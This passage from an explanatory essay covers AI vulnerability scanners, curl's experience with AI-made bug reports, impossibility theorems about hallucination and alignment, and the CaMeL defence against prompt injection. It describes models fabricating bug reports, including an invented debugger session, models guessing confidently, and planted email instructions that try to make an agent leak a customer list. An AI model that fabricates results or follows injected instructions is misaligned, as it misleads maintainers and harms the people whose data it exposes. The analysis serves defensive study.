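where *π* is the share of functions that are vulnerable, *s* the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* the share of sound functions that it flags. Changing one number at a time shows which matter most:

| Change | True reports | False reports | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 50 | 15% |
| Detector catches every vulnerable function | 10 | 50 | 17% |
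| Detector flags only 1% of sound functions | 9 | 10 | 48% |
| Only 1 function in 1,000 is vulnerable | 0.9 | 50 | 2% |

Flagging fewer sound functions improves the list much more than catching the last vulnerable one, which hardly changes it. Maintainers of a well-kept project can expect results like those in the bottom row. Each repair leaves fewer vulnerable functions to find, so the next alarm is less likely to be true even with the same detector.

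### AISLE's test of small models

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Mythos had found thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software. Days later, in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Stanislav Fort argued that much cheaper models could do much of the same analysis. Fort is the founder and chief scientist of AISLE, which sells a system for finding and repairing vulnerabilities. The system uses models from several developers, so AISLE has a commercial interest in his conclusion that the system matters more than the model.

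AISLE gave eight models a single function from the FreeBSD operating system, in which Mythos had found a 17-year-old flaw. In the prompt, AISLE explained that the function handles data from the network and identified the value that a sender controls. All eight models found the flaw, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters per token. Results varied on a subtler flaw in another operating system, OpenBSD. GPT-OSS-120b, which uses 5.1 billion parameters per token, worked out the whole flaw from one prompt, while Qwen3 32B's output described the code as robust.

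AISLE also tested for false alarms with a short Java program that looks open to SQL injection but discards the user's input. The small GPT-OSS-20b and the open model DeepSeek R1 detected this, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the very large GPT-4.5 did not. Fort describes the results as close to inverse scaling, in which smaller models do better.

Fort's full results only weakly support that description. GPT-OSS-20b did better than the larger GPT-OSS-120b, but Gemini 2.5 Pro was right in all three runs while the lighter Gemini 2.5 Flash was wrong in all three, and Claude Opus 4.6 passed where the smaller Haiku 4.5 failed. The results also come from a single program, which Fort thinks was probably in the models' training data. The test shows little more than that some cheap models avoided a false alarm that some expensive ones raised.

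After a reader suggested testing the repaired version of the FreeBSD function, AISLE ran six models three times on each version. The models flagged the flawed version in all 18 runs, but that result means little by itself because they also flagged the repaired version in 12 of 18. A detector with those rates would produce 10 true reports and 660 false ones from the 1,000 functions in the example. That estimate is too pessimistic for ordinary code, which usually looks less like flawed code than a repaired function does.

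Different models also did well on different tests. GPT-OSS-120b judged the repaired function correctly every time but failed on the Java program, and GPT-OSS-20b did the reverse.

Recognising a flaw in a function that someone has already picked out is also much easier than finding it in an operating system. A commenter in the online discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared AISLE's task to finding a needle among two pieces of straw instead of in a haystack. Fort accepts that his results are an upper bound on how well the models would do in a fully autonomous scan, but replies that well-designed software can pick out the suspicious functions before a model reads them.

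*System Over Model* later reported that AISLE's program nano-analyzer used small models to search a whole codebase and detected the same FreeBSD flaw in repeated tests. The program also found new bugs that FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed. This is good evidence that small models can take part in a search. The search's usefulness still depends on how many false alarms it produces, because a program that flags enough functions will eventually flag the right one.

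### What running the code changes

A company can reduce false alarms by accepting only reports with a working proof of concept. In the example of 1,000 functions, suppose the model can write one for 7 of the 9 real flaws. Suppose it also writes one for a false alarm, perhaps by calling a function in a way the real program never does. Engineers then have 8 reports to read instead of 59, and 7 of the 8 describe real flaws.

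This way, the company misses two real flaws that the model found but could not demonstrate. That is usually a good trade when engineers' time is scarce, and it improves with more capable models because they can write more of the demonstrations.

The company has to run the proof of concept itself, because a model can write a record of a test without running anything. Slides from an October 2026 talk, Stenberg's *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, examine a report sent to curl that named a function that doesn't exist and included a debugger session, with the contents of the processor's registers, from a crash that never happened.

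### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the research agency of the US military, ran a two-year competition based on checks of this kind. In the August 2025 final, systems from seven teams searched 54 million lines of open-source code without human help. Trail of Bits (2025), the security company that came second, explains that teams earned points by finding flaws, proving they existed and patching them correctly.

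The organisers had planted flaws in the code, so they knew what there was to find. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives these combined results for all teams:

| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 37% | 86% (54 of 63) |
| Planted flaws patched | 25% | 68% (43 of 63) |

The 68% is a share of all 63 planted flaws, although DARPA describes it as a share of the flaws the teams identified. The teams patched 80% of the flaws they found. DARPA originally counted 70 planted flaws and later corrected the number, so older accounts give lower percentages.

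A company that runs only one of these systems should expect less than the combined total. According to NYU's *Alum-run cybersecurity company Trail of Bits wins big*, the runner-up's system, Buttercup, found 28 flaws and applied 19 patches. The rise between the two rounds cannot be credited to better language models alone, because the teams also had another year to improve the rest of their systems and the code was different.

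The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, 12 in Java code and 6 in C. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* lists 11 patches for them, all in Java. In three of those cases, the team had no input that triggered the flaw. With so few cases, it is hard to tell whether real flaws in C are harder to patch or the teams were unlucky.

Planting flaws shows how many flaws a search missed, which an ordinary scan can't show. Nine of the 63 planted flaws were missed by all seven systems. A company could plant flaws in a copy of its own code to estimate how many flaws a scanner misses, although the estimate holds only for flaws like the planted ones.

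DARPA arranged for the finalists to release all seven systems as open source and added $1.4 million in prizes for integrating them into critical software.

### From invented reports to real bugs at curl

The flaws in curl are accidental rather than planted, and its maintainers aren't paid for each report they read. In 2019 the project began rewarding people who reported vulnerabilities, and it paid out over $100,000 for 87 confirmed ones. Stenberg, in posts collected under *Tag Archives*, reports that more than 15% of submissions used to describe real vulnerabilities. In 2025 the share fell below 5% as people sent in flaws that language models had made up. The project stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026.

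Within three months the share was back at 15% to 16%, even though reports arrived at about twice the 2025 rate (Stenberg, *High-Quality Chaos*, 2026). By October, Stenberg's *ignore the slop* (2026) described invented reports as practically gone. Reporters now commonly send a working proof of concept, which used to take a lot of skill but now takes "a prompt or two".

Ending the payments may have driven away careless reporters while the models were improving, so curl's numbers alone can't separate the two causes. But maintainers of more than twenty other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they saw the same trend. Better tools are therefore the more likely explanation for most of the change.

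Better reports created a different problem, because plausible reports take longer to check than obvious inventions. Stenberg estimates that each plausible report takes hours to days. The project stopped accepting new reports in July to relieve its security team. In October, Stenberg counted about 10 new reports a day in his newsletter *Daniel's week* (2026). The project then began to handle low- and medium-severity reports in public, partly so that outsiders could help assess them, as Stenberg explains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026).

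In November curl received 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once from OSS-Scanner, Anthropic's free scanning service for open-source projects. They came with proofs of concept, so they show what remains in doubt after a claim has passed that check. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' verdicts:

| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
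| Completely wrong | 1 |

OSS-Scanner found a real problem in 41 of 45 cases (91%) but a vulnerability in only 5 (11%). A proof of concept shows that a program misbehaves, but not whether an attacker could create the conditions for it or whether the harm would be serious enough to matter. Stenberg says human reporters misjudge this too.

Part of the gap arose because curl had been raising its threshold for what counts as a vulnerability, and nobody had given the scanner the new standard. The project publishes examples of problems it does not accept as vulnerabilities. A tester could add them to the scanner's instructions and count how many of the 36 ordinary bugs it still reports as vulnerabilities.

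The fix suggested in the completely wrong finding would have replaced correct code with code that had the flaw it was meant to remove. Rerunning a proof of concept might not have revealed this, since the proof and the fix came from the same misunderstanding.

Three months earlier, AISLE had done far better on the same project. AISLE (2026) reports that it sent curl 29 findings in August, of which the maintainers judged 28 valid and published 24 as vulnerabilities. These figures come from the company's own press release, but Stenberg's *A curl audit by Aisle* (2026) also praises the accuracy of its work. Stenberg credits "a team of skilled humans" behind the tool, who presumably removed many weak findings before sending the rest to curl. AISLE also searched first, which left fewer flaws for OSS-Scanner to find, and curl's threshold was rising. The comparison can't show whose model is better,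 but it suggests that careful filtering before submission helps a lot.

### Whether better models check themselves better

Companies would save a lot of work if a model could do this filtering itself. In the Mythos scan of curl in May, the model rechecked the source code for every suspected flaw before recording it, and listed five vulnerabilities as "confirmed". The maintainers accepted one. Three of the others were behaviour that curl's documentation already describes, and the last was an ordinary bug. The recheck may have removed many worse candidates, but passing it did not mean that the maintainers would consider a finding a vulnerability.

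Newer models do not steadily improve at detecting their own errors. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 is more accurate overall than Opus 4.8 but makes slightly more false factual claims. Anthropic also found a surprising number of cases where Opus 5 answered confidently despite being unsure.

More correct answers and more false ones can go together if a model declines to answer less often. In this invented example, both models get the same 100 questions:

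| | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| Newer model | 60 | 22 | 18 |

The newer model makes more false statements, although each of its answers is slightly more likely to be right (73% against 71%). Anthropic describes this kind of shift in Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026. Mythos 5.1 declines to answer less often than Mythos 5 and gives both more correct and more incorrect answers, with a slightly lower net score. By contrast, Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 invents facts markedly less than Sonnet 4.6.

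Self-checking has both improved and worsened, so it seems limited more by training than by capability. Developers influence how readily a model answers, and a more capable model can be more willing to guess after training. These results concern factual questions, though, and a model may judge its own bug reports better or worse than its knowledge of facts.

Unwarranted confidence makes a model's reports harder to use. When a model reports real and imagined flaws with equal confidence, engineers have to check both. If its confidence were reliable, they could start with the high-confidence findings and leave the rest.

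More self-checking does not necessarily improve a model's work. Zvi reports in *Claude Opus 5* that Anthropic attributed some of the model's weaker results on biology tasks to unproductive self-verification, in which it put effort into confirming its work without improving it.

### A second model with the same errors

Checking reports with a second model helps only if that model makes different mistakes. In the example of 1,000 functions, the first detector left 9 true reports and about 50 false ones. Suppose a second detector with the same error rates reviews them all. If its mistakes are independent, it wrongly confirms 5% of the false reports, leaving the engineers with about 8 true reports and 2 or 3 false ones. If it repeats half of the first detector's mistakes, about 25 false reports remain. If it repeats them all, it confirms every false report and the list doesn't change.

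If two detectors each miss 10% of flaws and their misses are independent, together they miss only 1%. If they have identical blind spots, together they still miss 10%, because the second catches nothing the first one missed.

AISLE's test of the repaired FreeBSD function is a small example of different models making the same mistake. The 12 false alarms came from five models by five developers. Four of the six models flagged the function in most of their runs, so a majority vote would have overruled the two that usually got it right. Many of the false alarms also relied on the same argument, that an attacker could get past the new length check with a negative number. The argument is wrong because the program stores the length as a type of number that cannot be negative.

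One function can't show how often models share errors, and this one may have been confusing. But there are reasons to expect shared errors. Models from different companies learn from much of the same public code, and attacks that hijack one often work on others. A misleading function name or planted comment also reaches every model that reads the file.

A second check is more useful if it works differently from the first. An engineer can test the argument about negative lengths by compiling the repaired function and passing it the bytes that would represent −1. The program reads them as a very large positive number, and the length check rejects it, even if several models predicted otherwise.

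## What the impossibility proofs establish

Undecidability is the oldest of several mathematical results that seem to limit security tools. Different newer theorems show that language models must fail at hard computations, that they must invent facts, and that some prompt can always make them produce unwanted output. Each result holds only under its own assumptions, which real security tools often don't meet.

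### Rice's theorem

In 1951 Henry Gordon Rice proved that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial property of behaviour. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. The theorem applies only to what programs do, such as sending a file to a stranger. A text search can still determine whether a program's text contains the word "send".

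The proof builds on the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program stops on a given input. Suppose a program *H* could always do this. Someone could then write a program *D* that reads another program's text, uses *H* to predict whether that program stops when given its own text as input, and does the opposite. When *D* is given its own text, it stops exactly when *H* predicts that it won't. *H* is therefore wrong about *D*, so no such *H* exists.

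Now suppose the company had a perfect scanner for programs that leak its customer file. To find out whether program *a* stops on input *i*, an engineer could write a new program *t* with two steps:

1. Run *a* on *i*, sealed off so that it can't leak anything.
2. Leak the customer file.

Program *t* reaches the second step only if *a* stops. The perfect scanner's verdict on *t* would therefore solve the halting problem without the engineer having to run *t*, so the scanner can't exist either.

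The proof does not depend on how the scanner works, so it applies to a language model of any size, a traditional code analyser, and a person following any method that a computer could carry out. The limit is therefore no reason to prefer an engineer or an older tool to a model.

### What Rice's theorem still allows

The theorem rules out a scanner that always answers and is always right, for all programs. A scanner can avoid this limit if it sometimes gives no answer, is sometimes wrong, or handles only some programs.

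Some analysers make only one kind of error. An analyser that flags every program it cannot prove safe catches every leak but also raises false alarms. One that reports only leaks it has observed while running the program raises no false alarms but misses some leaks. The type checkers in many programming languages take the first approach, rejecting every program that might mix up numbers and text, including some that never would.

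Other tools are designed to cover only some programs. Rice's theorem does not show that any particular program is impossible to judge, so a scanner could be right about every program the company will ever own without contradicting the theorem.

The proof also assumes unlimited memory. On a real computer, one could in principle run a program until it stops or returns to an earlier state, which would mean that it loops forever. But a kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible states, or about 10^2466, so this method is impractical for most programs.

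Undecidability is a poor explanation for the flaws that models miss on benchmarks. Somebody has already found each flaw listed in a benchmark's answer key, so there is evidently a way to find it. According to CSET, most flaws discovered each year are variants of known patterns, which suits language models well.

### Limited computation per token

*Hallucination Stations* (Sikka and Sikka, 2025) bases an impossibility claim on the limited computation a language model does for each token it writes. For *N* tokens, each represented by *d* numbers, attention (the step that combines information across tokens) takes about *N*² · *d* operations, and Sikka and Sikka treat this as all the computation available to the model. Their theorem is that if a prompt of *N* tokens contains a task of size *n*, smaller than *N*, that takes on the order of *n*³ steps or more, a language model or an agent built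 on one "will unavoidably hallucinate". They also count a correct answer reached by luck as a hallucination.

The proof relies on the time-hierarchy theorem from 1965, which shows that giving computers more time lets them solve more problems. A model therefore cannot finish a computation that needs more steps than it performs. This core argument is sound, but the examples and the formula are weaker.

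One of the examples is multiplying two matrices, or square tables of numbers, with *n* rows each. The standard method takes about *n*³ steps, although faster methods exist. The two matrices contain 2*n*² numbers, so a prompt that spells them out has at least 2*n*² tokens. The formula then allows at least 4*n*⁴ · *d* operations, more than the standard method needs.

The paper's own measurement also fits the formula badly. A Llama model with about 3.2 billion parameters used 109,243,372,873 operations on any input of 17 tokens. With *d* at about 3,000, the formula gives less than a million. The measured count is 6.4 billion operations per token, or about two per parameter. The budget therefore grows with the size of the model, although a task whose computation grows exponentially will still exceed it.

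A better example is the travelling salesperson problem, in which an agent claims to have found the shortest round trip through *n* cities. Adding up the length of the trip is easy. To show that no other trip is shorter, a checker that compares them all has to go through (*n* − 1)!/2 routes. There is also an exact method that reuses partial results and takes roughly *n*² · 2^*n* steps:

| Cities | Routes to compare | Steps with the better method |
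|---|---|---|
| 10 | 181,440 | about 100,000 |
| 20 | about 6 × 10^16 | about 4 × 10^8 |
| 40 | about 10^46 | about 2 × 10^15 |

An ordinary computer can run the better method on 20 cities in seconds, but 40 cities would take weeks and far more memory than it has. Both columns grow exponentially, but the method determines how many cities make the problem unmanageable, and a model may have learned the better method.

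### Whether longer reasoning and tools escape the limit

A reasoning model writes many tokens before it answers, and it does more computation with each one. If the model can do at most *B* operations per token and the task needs *C*, it needs at least *C*/*B* tokens. A laptop processor similarly does a small, fixed amount of work per step and solves long problems by taking many steps.

Sikka and Sikka doubt that this closes the gap, because each reasoning step is still subject to the same limit and models get far fewer reasoning tokens than many tasks would take. They present this as an intuition and leave the rigorous analysis to later work. The first reason is weak, because any computation that a computer can do breaks down into small steps. The second is correct for many tasks, but developers can raise the token budget.

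As evidence, they cite research at Apple in which reasoning models collapsed on harder versions of the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle that takes 2^*n* − 1 moves with *n* discs. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, object that flaws in the experimental set-up confound the result, and reinterpret the collapse as an "agentic gap". With 20 discs, the solution has more than a million moves, and writing them all out is a different skill from knowing how to solve the puzzle. A model that can run code only has to write a program of a few lines that prints every move.

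Tools help in the same way with the 20 cities. The model writes a short program, and the computer does the 400 million steps. Sikka and Sikka accept that several models together can do more than one, and they mention work on combining models with more rigorous methods. An agent with a shell is already such a combination, so little of their claim about agents remains. The structural limit still applies to a model that has to answer alone within a fixed number of tokens. Tools don't make exponential problems easy, and the agent's program could also fail on a 100-city route chosen to be difficult.

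Sikka and Sikka also conclude that models cannot check some of each other's results. That is true of claims like "no shorter route exists", but many security claims are much easier to check. If a bug report includes a proof of concept, for example, an engineer can run it.

Coverage of the paper went well beyond its argument, though Landymore, in *AI Agents Are Mathematically Incapable of Doing Functional Work, Paper Finds*, does note that it is not peer-reviewed. CipherWatch's *The Hallucination Problem in Your AI Security Tools Is Not Getting Fixed* tells security teams that the limits "cannot be trained away". The article recommends using models for verification but not for reconstructing attacks from partial records. The paper does not support that division, since it treats verifying a task as often harder than doing it. An investigator with partial records usually lacks information that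 no amount of computation would supply.

### Why a model trained on true statements still invents some

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that a *base model* makes errors even if every statement in its training text is true. A base model has learned to imitate a body of text but has had no further training.

The proof turns the model into a classifier that sorts true statements from false ones. Let *V* be the set of plausible true statements and *E* the set of plausible false ones, with |*V*| and |*E*| their sizes. The classifier accepts a statement if the model would produce it with a probability above 1/|*E*|. The test is half true statements from the training source and half random false ones. Then

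error rate of the model ≥ 2 · (error rate of the classifier) − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*

Here *δ* measures poor calibration. It is the difference between how often the training source and the model produce statements that the classifier accepts.

If the classifier accepts a false statement, the model gives that statement a probability above 1/|*E*|, which adds directly to the model's error rate. If the classifier rejects a true statement, the model gives that statement too little probability. A calibrated model still produces rejected statements about as often as the training source does, so the missing probability has to go to other rejected statements. At most |*V*|/|*E*| of it can go to true statements, and the rest goes to false ones.

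The bound matters most for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If the training data doesn't mention someone's birthday, no classifier can tell the right date from the 364 wrong ones. The share of training examples whose fact appears only once, *s*, gives an estimate of how much remains unseen. For birthdays, with *N* training examples, the following holds with a probability of at least 99%:

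error rate ≥ *s* − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

If *s* is 20% and the model is perfectly calibrated, its error rate is at least about 18% for 100 million examples and 8% for one million. A larger model can't get below this bound, because the bound holds for every learning algorithm. Security work also has facts of this kind, such as a flaw's number in the public register, which a model can't work out from the program's code.

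The definition of a hallucination matters when someone applies such a theorem to security tools. Kalai and Vempala proved a special case earlier, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). In their framework, as *Innovation* (2026) explains, a fact is a statement that the source of the training documents can produce. A correct report of a flaw that nobody has documented could therefore count as a hallucination.

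### Why a model that can abstain need not hallucinate

Kalai and colleagues reject the common conclusion that hallucination is inevitable. Their counterexample is a system that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise outputs "I don't know", so it never invents anything. The theorem applies to models that are well calibrated, in the sense that they imitate their training text well, and this system does not. Developers can also train a language model away from such imitation.

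"Why Language Models Hallucinate" attributes much of the remaining hallucination to how developers grade models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examines give no credit for "I don't know", so a guess can gain points but never lose any. One of the nine is SWE-bench, the basis of the SWE-bench Verified coding test. Searching the web reduces hallucination but doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a model still scores better by guessing when the search fails.

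Their remedy is to state a confidence target *t* in the test instructions. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model that is right with probability *p* can then expect

*p* − (1 − *p*) · *t*/(1 − *t*)

points for answering, which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. With a target of 90%, a wrong answer costs 9 points.

The penalty for wrong answers can change which model looks better. In the invented comparison of 100 questions, the newer model gave 60 correct and 22 wrong answers, and the older one gave 50 correct and 20 wrong. If each wrong answer loses 1 point, the newer model scores higher, with 38 to the older one's 30. If each loses 9 points, the older model scores higher, with −130 to the newer one's −138, though both would have scored higher by declining every question. A company could score a code scanner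 in the same way, with a penalty based on the time its engineers lose on a false report.

On this account, inventing facts is mainly a training limit, since developers can reward a model for answering "don't know" when it lacks a fact. That reward doesn't supply the missing fact, though. A scanner that answered "don't know" about every function would avoid all errors without finding any flaws.

### Behaviours that training makes rare

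Safety training usually makes bad behaviour rarer without removing it completely. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, examine what an attacker can do with the remainder. They describe the model's output as a mixture of two sources of text:

*P* = *α* · *P*₋ + (1 − *α*) · *P*₊

The theorem applies to a model that is a mixture of two sources, *P*₋, which behaves badly, and *P*₊, which behaves well. The share of *P*₋ in the mixture before any prompt is *α*. For any *α* above zero, however small, some prompt makes the model behave almost as badly as *P*₋ alone. Making *α* a thousand times smaller adds only a fixed amount to the prompt length that the theorem guarantees will be enough.

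In the proof, a prompt shifts the balance between the two sources, much as evidence shifts the odds between two explanations. A low starting share delays the shift but can't rule it out. Protective standing instructions, or choosing the best of several answers, can make the necessary prompt longer, but such a prompt still exists.

The formula assumes very little, because any distribution can be split into two parts. The stronger assumptions are that *P*₋ behaves badly in every context and that the two parts remain distinguishable however long the text gets. If training makes the parts alike in some contexts, the guarantee may no longer hold.

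Wolf and colleagues couldn't extract the two sources from a real model, so they trained copies of Llama 2 to stand in for the bad one. The chat model's behaviour then shifted within a few sentences, roughly as the theory predicts. They estimated that the distance between good and bad behaviour was about five times as large in the chat model as in the model before safety training. They therefore conjectured that such training makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to bring out. The experiment supports the theory for one older family of models, but it can't show whether the assumptions hold for models that developers have since trained against adaptive attackers.

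Like the argument about the missing boundary between instructions and data, this result means the company can't have a guarantee, but this result has been proved for an idealised model. The proof covers what the model writes when only text influences it. It doesn't cover software that blocks harmful tool calls, or the methods Wolf and colleagues recommend, which alter the model's internal state while it runs. They also note that capping prompt length could help in theory.

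### Worst cases and averages

If a tool fails on input *x* with probability *e*(*x*), and *x* turns up in ordinary use with probability *D*(*x*), then

average failure rate = sum over all *x* of *D*(*x*) · *e*(*x*)

worst-case failure rate = largest *e*(*x*)

Rice's theorem and the result by Wolf and colleagues concern the worst case. They show that every tool of a certain kind fails on some input, but not how often such inputs occur. The bound by Kalai and colleagues concerns an average, so it yields a percentage.

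Worst-case theorems usually let an adversary choose the problem after the algorithm is fixed. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) contains an extreme example, in which an algorithm has to produce correct strings from an unknown language (a set of strings). For some collections of languages, an adversary who knows the algorithm can choose the language and the examples so that the algorithm never produces a correct string. A different algorithm might do well on that choice, but the adversary could then make another choice that defeats it.

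Several proofs that hallucination is inevitable work like the proof about *H* and *D*, by constructing a question that a given model must get wrong. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) argues that such results need careful interpretation in practice. Hallucinations can be both inevitable and very rare, because the constructed questions may almost never come up.

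The phrase "limits of alignment" can refer to either kind of result. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) calculates the best trade-off between the average reward a model earns and how far training moves it from its starting point. Generating several answers and keeping the best comes close to this optimum. But Wolf and colleagues prove that the same method can't guarantee good behaviour against an attacker, so a model can be nearly as good as possible on average and still fail on an input chosen to make it fail.

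Suppose the email agent fails on one message in a billion and the company receives 10,000 messages a day. If messages arrive at random, the first failure will take about 274 years on average, but an attacker who knows a message that causes a failure can send it immediately.

The attacker still has to find an input that causes the failure, and proving that one exists doesn't show how much effort finding it takes. Similarly, someone guessing an encryption key knows that a correct key exists but may still be unable to find it. The worst case is relevant when an opponent can choose the input, has the means to search for a failure, and gains enough from a single success to justify the search. The email agent meets the first condition if it reads mail from strangers. How far it meets the second depends on how many attempts attackers get and how much they learn from each, and the third depends on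 what the agent can do.

How well a scanner's past detection rate predicts its future performance depends on whose code it scans. If a company reviews its own engineers' code for accidental flaws, nobody has written that code to defeat the scanner, so the detection rate on similar code is a reasonable guide. If the company instead scans programs that strangers send in, the rate is a poor guide, because the author of a malicious program can keep rewriting it until the scanner passes it. Even in the first case, a low failure rate can make people careless, and Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) warns that users may stop checking a tool that is usually right.

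## The same model in a differently built system

Even if some prompt can always make a model write something harmful, software around the model can limit what that output does. Rebuilding the system around the same model can also help show what caused a failure. If the failure disappears, the cause lay at least partly in the system. But a better model might also have removed the failure, so this experiment alone can't show that the limit was structural.

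### One request through CaMeL

Researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published CaMeL in 2025. It works outside the model to separate instructions from data, whereas ASIDE and similar methods try to separate them inside it. CaMeL builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to split an agent into two models, one that can use tools but never reads untrusted text and one that reads untrusted text but has no tools.

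Suppose an employee asks the email agent to send Anna a summary of a supplier's latest offer. The *privileged model* sees only this request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a short program:

```
offer = find_latest_email(sender="supplier")
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise the offer", offer)
send_email(to="Anna", body=summary)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and passes it to the *quarantined model*. If the email contains a planted instruction to send the customer list to a stranger, the quarantined model may try to follow it, but it can only write something odd in the summary. The program has no step that opens the customer list, and the privileged model won't add one because it never receives the email.

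If *u* is the user's request and *d* the untrusted data, then

plan(*u*, *d*) = plan(*u*) for every *d*

A parameterised query gives a database the same kind of protection. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, call this property *control-flow integrity*.

A fixed plan is not enough when an attacker can change what goes into one of its steps. If the employee asks the agent to send a form to "the address in the supplier's email", the attacker may be able to choose the recipient. CaMeL therefore labels each value with its source and who may read it. The interpreter passes these labels on when it computes one value from another, so a summary of the email inherits the email's labels. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy the company set in advance. The policy might forbid sending private data to anyone without permission to read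 it. Persuasive wording in an email does not affect this check, because no language model makes the decision.

### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

Developers often test such designs on AgentDojo, which has 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, banking, messaging and travel settings. Pairing the tasks with planted attacks gives 629 attack cases. *AgentSys* (2026) reports that CaMeL cut the attack success rate against GPT-4o-mini from 30.7% to zero, but also reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 63.5% to 30.0%.

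In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran CaMeL on the banking tasks with and without its policy checks, which shows what the fixed plan and the policy each contribute.

| Model | Policy checks | Tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Off | 32 of 48 (66.7%) | 1 of 240 |
| GPT-5.2 | On | 18 of 48 (37.5%) | 0 of 231 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | Off | 34 of 48 (70.8%) | 4 of 382 |
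| MiMo-v2.5 | On | 18 of 48 (37.5%) | 0 of 357 |

The fixed plan alone stopped almost every attack. In 97 of the 144 pairings of task and attack, the attack needs an action that a plan for the user's task would never contain. The policy checks stopped the few remaining attacks, but nearly halved the number of completed tasks.

The 48 runs are three attempts at each of 16 tasks. With the checks on, Garby and colleagues report a margin of error of 26.6 points, which is only possible if each model completed six tasks on every attempt and never completed the other ten. An unreliable model would have completed some tasks once or twice, so this pattern suggests that the policy made the ten tasks impossible. Garby and colleagues likewise blame the strictness of the rules.

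Their own agent, Randori, has a looser rule. It can declare in advance, in its plan, that it will accept a particular untrusted value, such as the payment details in a bill. With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 75% of the tasks. Across three models, only two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to pay whatever a file said, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The agent lacked the same information as in the example of the supplier's new bank account, and no rule about data sources can supply it.

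*SecureClaw* (2026) compares CaMeL with two less strict systems on all of AgentDojo:

| System | Tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | 29 of 97 (29.9%) | 0 of 629 |
| SecureClaw | 59 of 97 (60.8%) | 4 of 629 (0.6%) |
| Progent | 59 of 97 (60.8%) | 24 of 629 (3.8%) |

Which system is better for a company depends on how much damage a successful attack would do. Suppose one task in 100 contains a planted attack. Over 10,000 tasks, SecureClaw would complete about 3,100 more than CaMeL and let through 0.6 attacks on average. CaMeL would be the better choice only if one successful attack did more damage than about 4,900 completed tasks are worth. That may be true of an agent that can make large payments, but probably not of one that sorts newsletters. Attackers who adapt to SecureClaw would probably succeed more often than the benchmark's fixed attacks, which would reduce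 its advantage.

### What stronger models change

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL with five models. They divided the tools in AgentDojo among several cooperating agents and ran 949 attacks per model, with no policies set. One of the researchers, Ilia Shumailov, also helped develop CaMeL.

| Model | Attack success without CaMeL | Attack success with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
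| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |

Flash Lite completed only 28% of the ordinary tasks, so it probably looks safe because it is weak. GPT-5.5 resisted every AgentDojo attack without CaMeL, but those attacks are too weak to show that a good enough model makes the redesign unnecessary. On Gray Swan's benchmark, an attacker given 15 attempts succeeded against GPT-5.5 about 21% of the time. CaMeL's protection against changes to the plan doesn't depend on which attacks the testers try.

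CaMeL seems to reduce task completion less when the model is stronger. On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, it lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average. For the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the loss was 13.4 points, which implies about 27 points for the other three. Most of the lost tasks failed because the privileged model had to write its whole program before it saw any data. A stronger model can anticipate more of what the data might contain, so this part of the loss behaves like a capability limit.

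The loss of completed tasks under the policies looks structural. In the banking tests, GPT-5.2 and MiMo-v2.5 completed different numbers of tasks without the policy checks but the same number with them. A better model can't complete a task that the rules forbid, so the company has to relax the rule or have a person approve the action.

### What the guarantee leaves out

CaMeL does not ensure that an answer is true. The supplier's email could lead the quarantined model to report a lower price than the one in the offer. Anna would then receive a false summary, even though the agent took only the steps in its plan and sent the summary only to her. In the competition scenario with the hidden contract deadline, CaMeL could stop the agent from marking the message as read, but the summary might still omit the deadline.

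The plan can also give an attacker too much freedom. In two of the attacks that succeeded without policy checks, the user asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a program with a separate branch for each tool, so whoever controlled the file could choose which tool the agent used. Control-flow integrity allows this because untrusted data may decide which branch of a plan runs, as long as it doesn't add new branches.

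The guarantee also depends on correct software. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter can lose track of a label when a secret determines which branch of a program runs. The secret can then influence a value that still counts as public. They also found that CaMeL's automatic retries can leak information, because each blocked attempt may reveal a little about the secret that caused the block. *CaMeLoT* (2026) criticises the policies for being "temporally local", meaning that they apply to one step at a time. A company might want a rule that covers more than one step, such as requiring a receipt after every payment.

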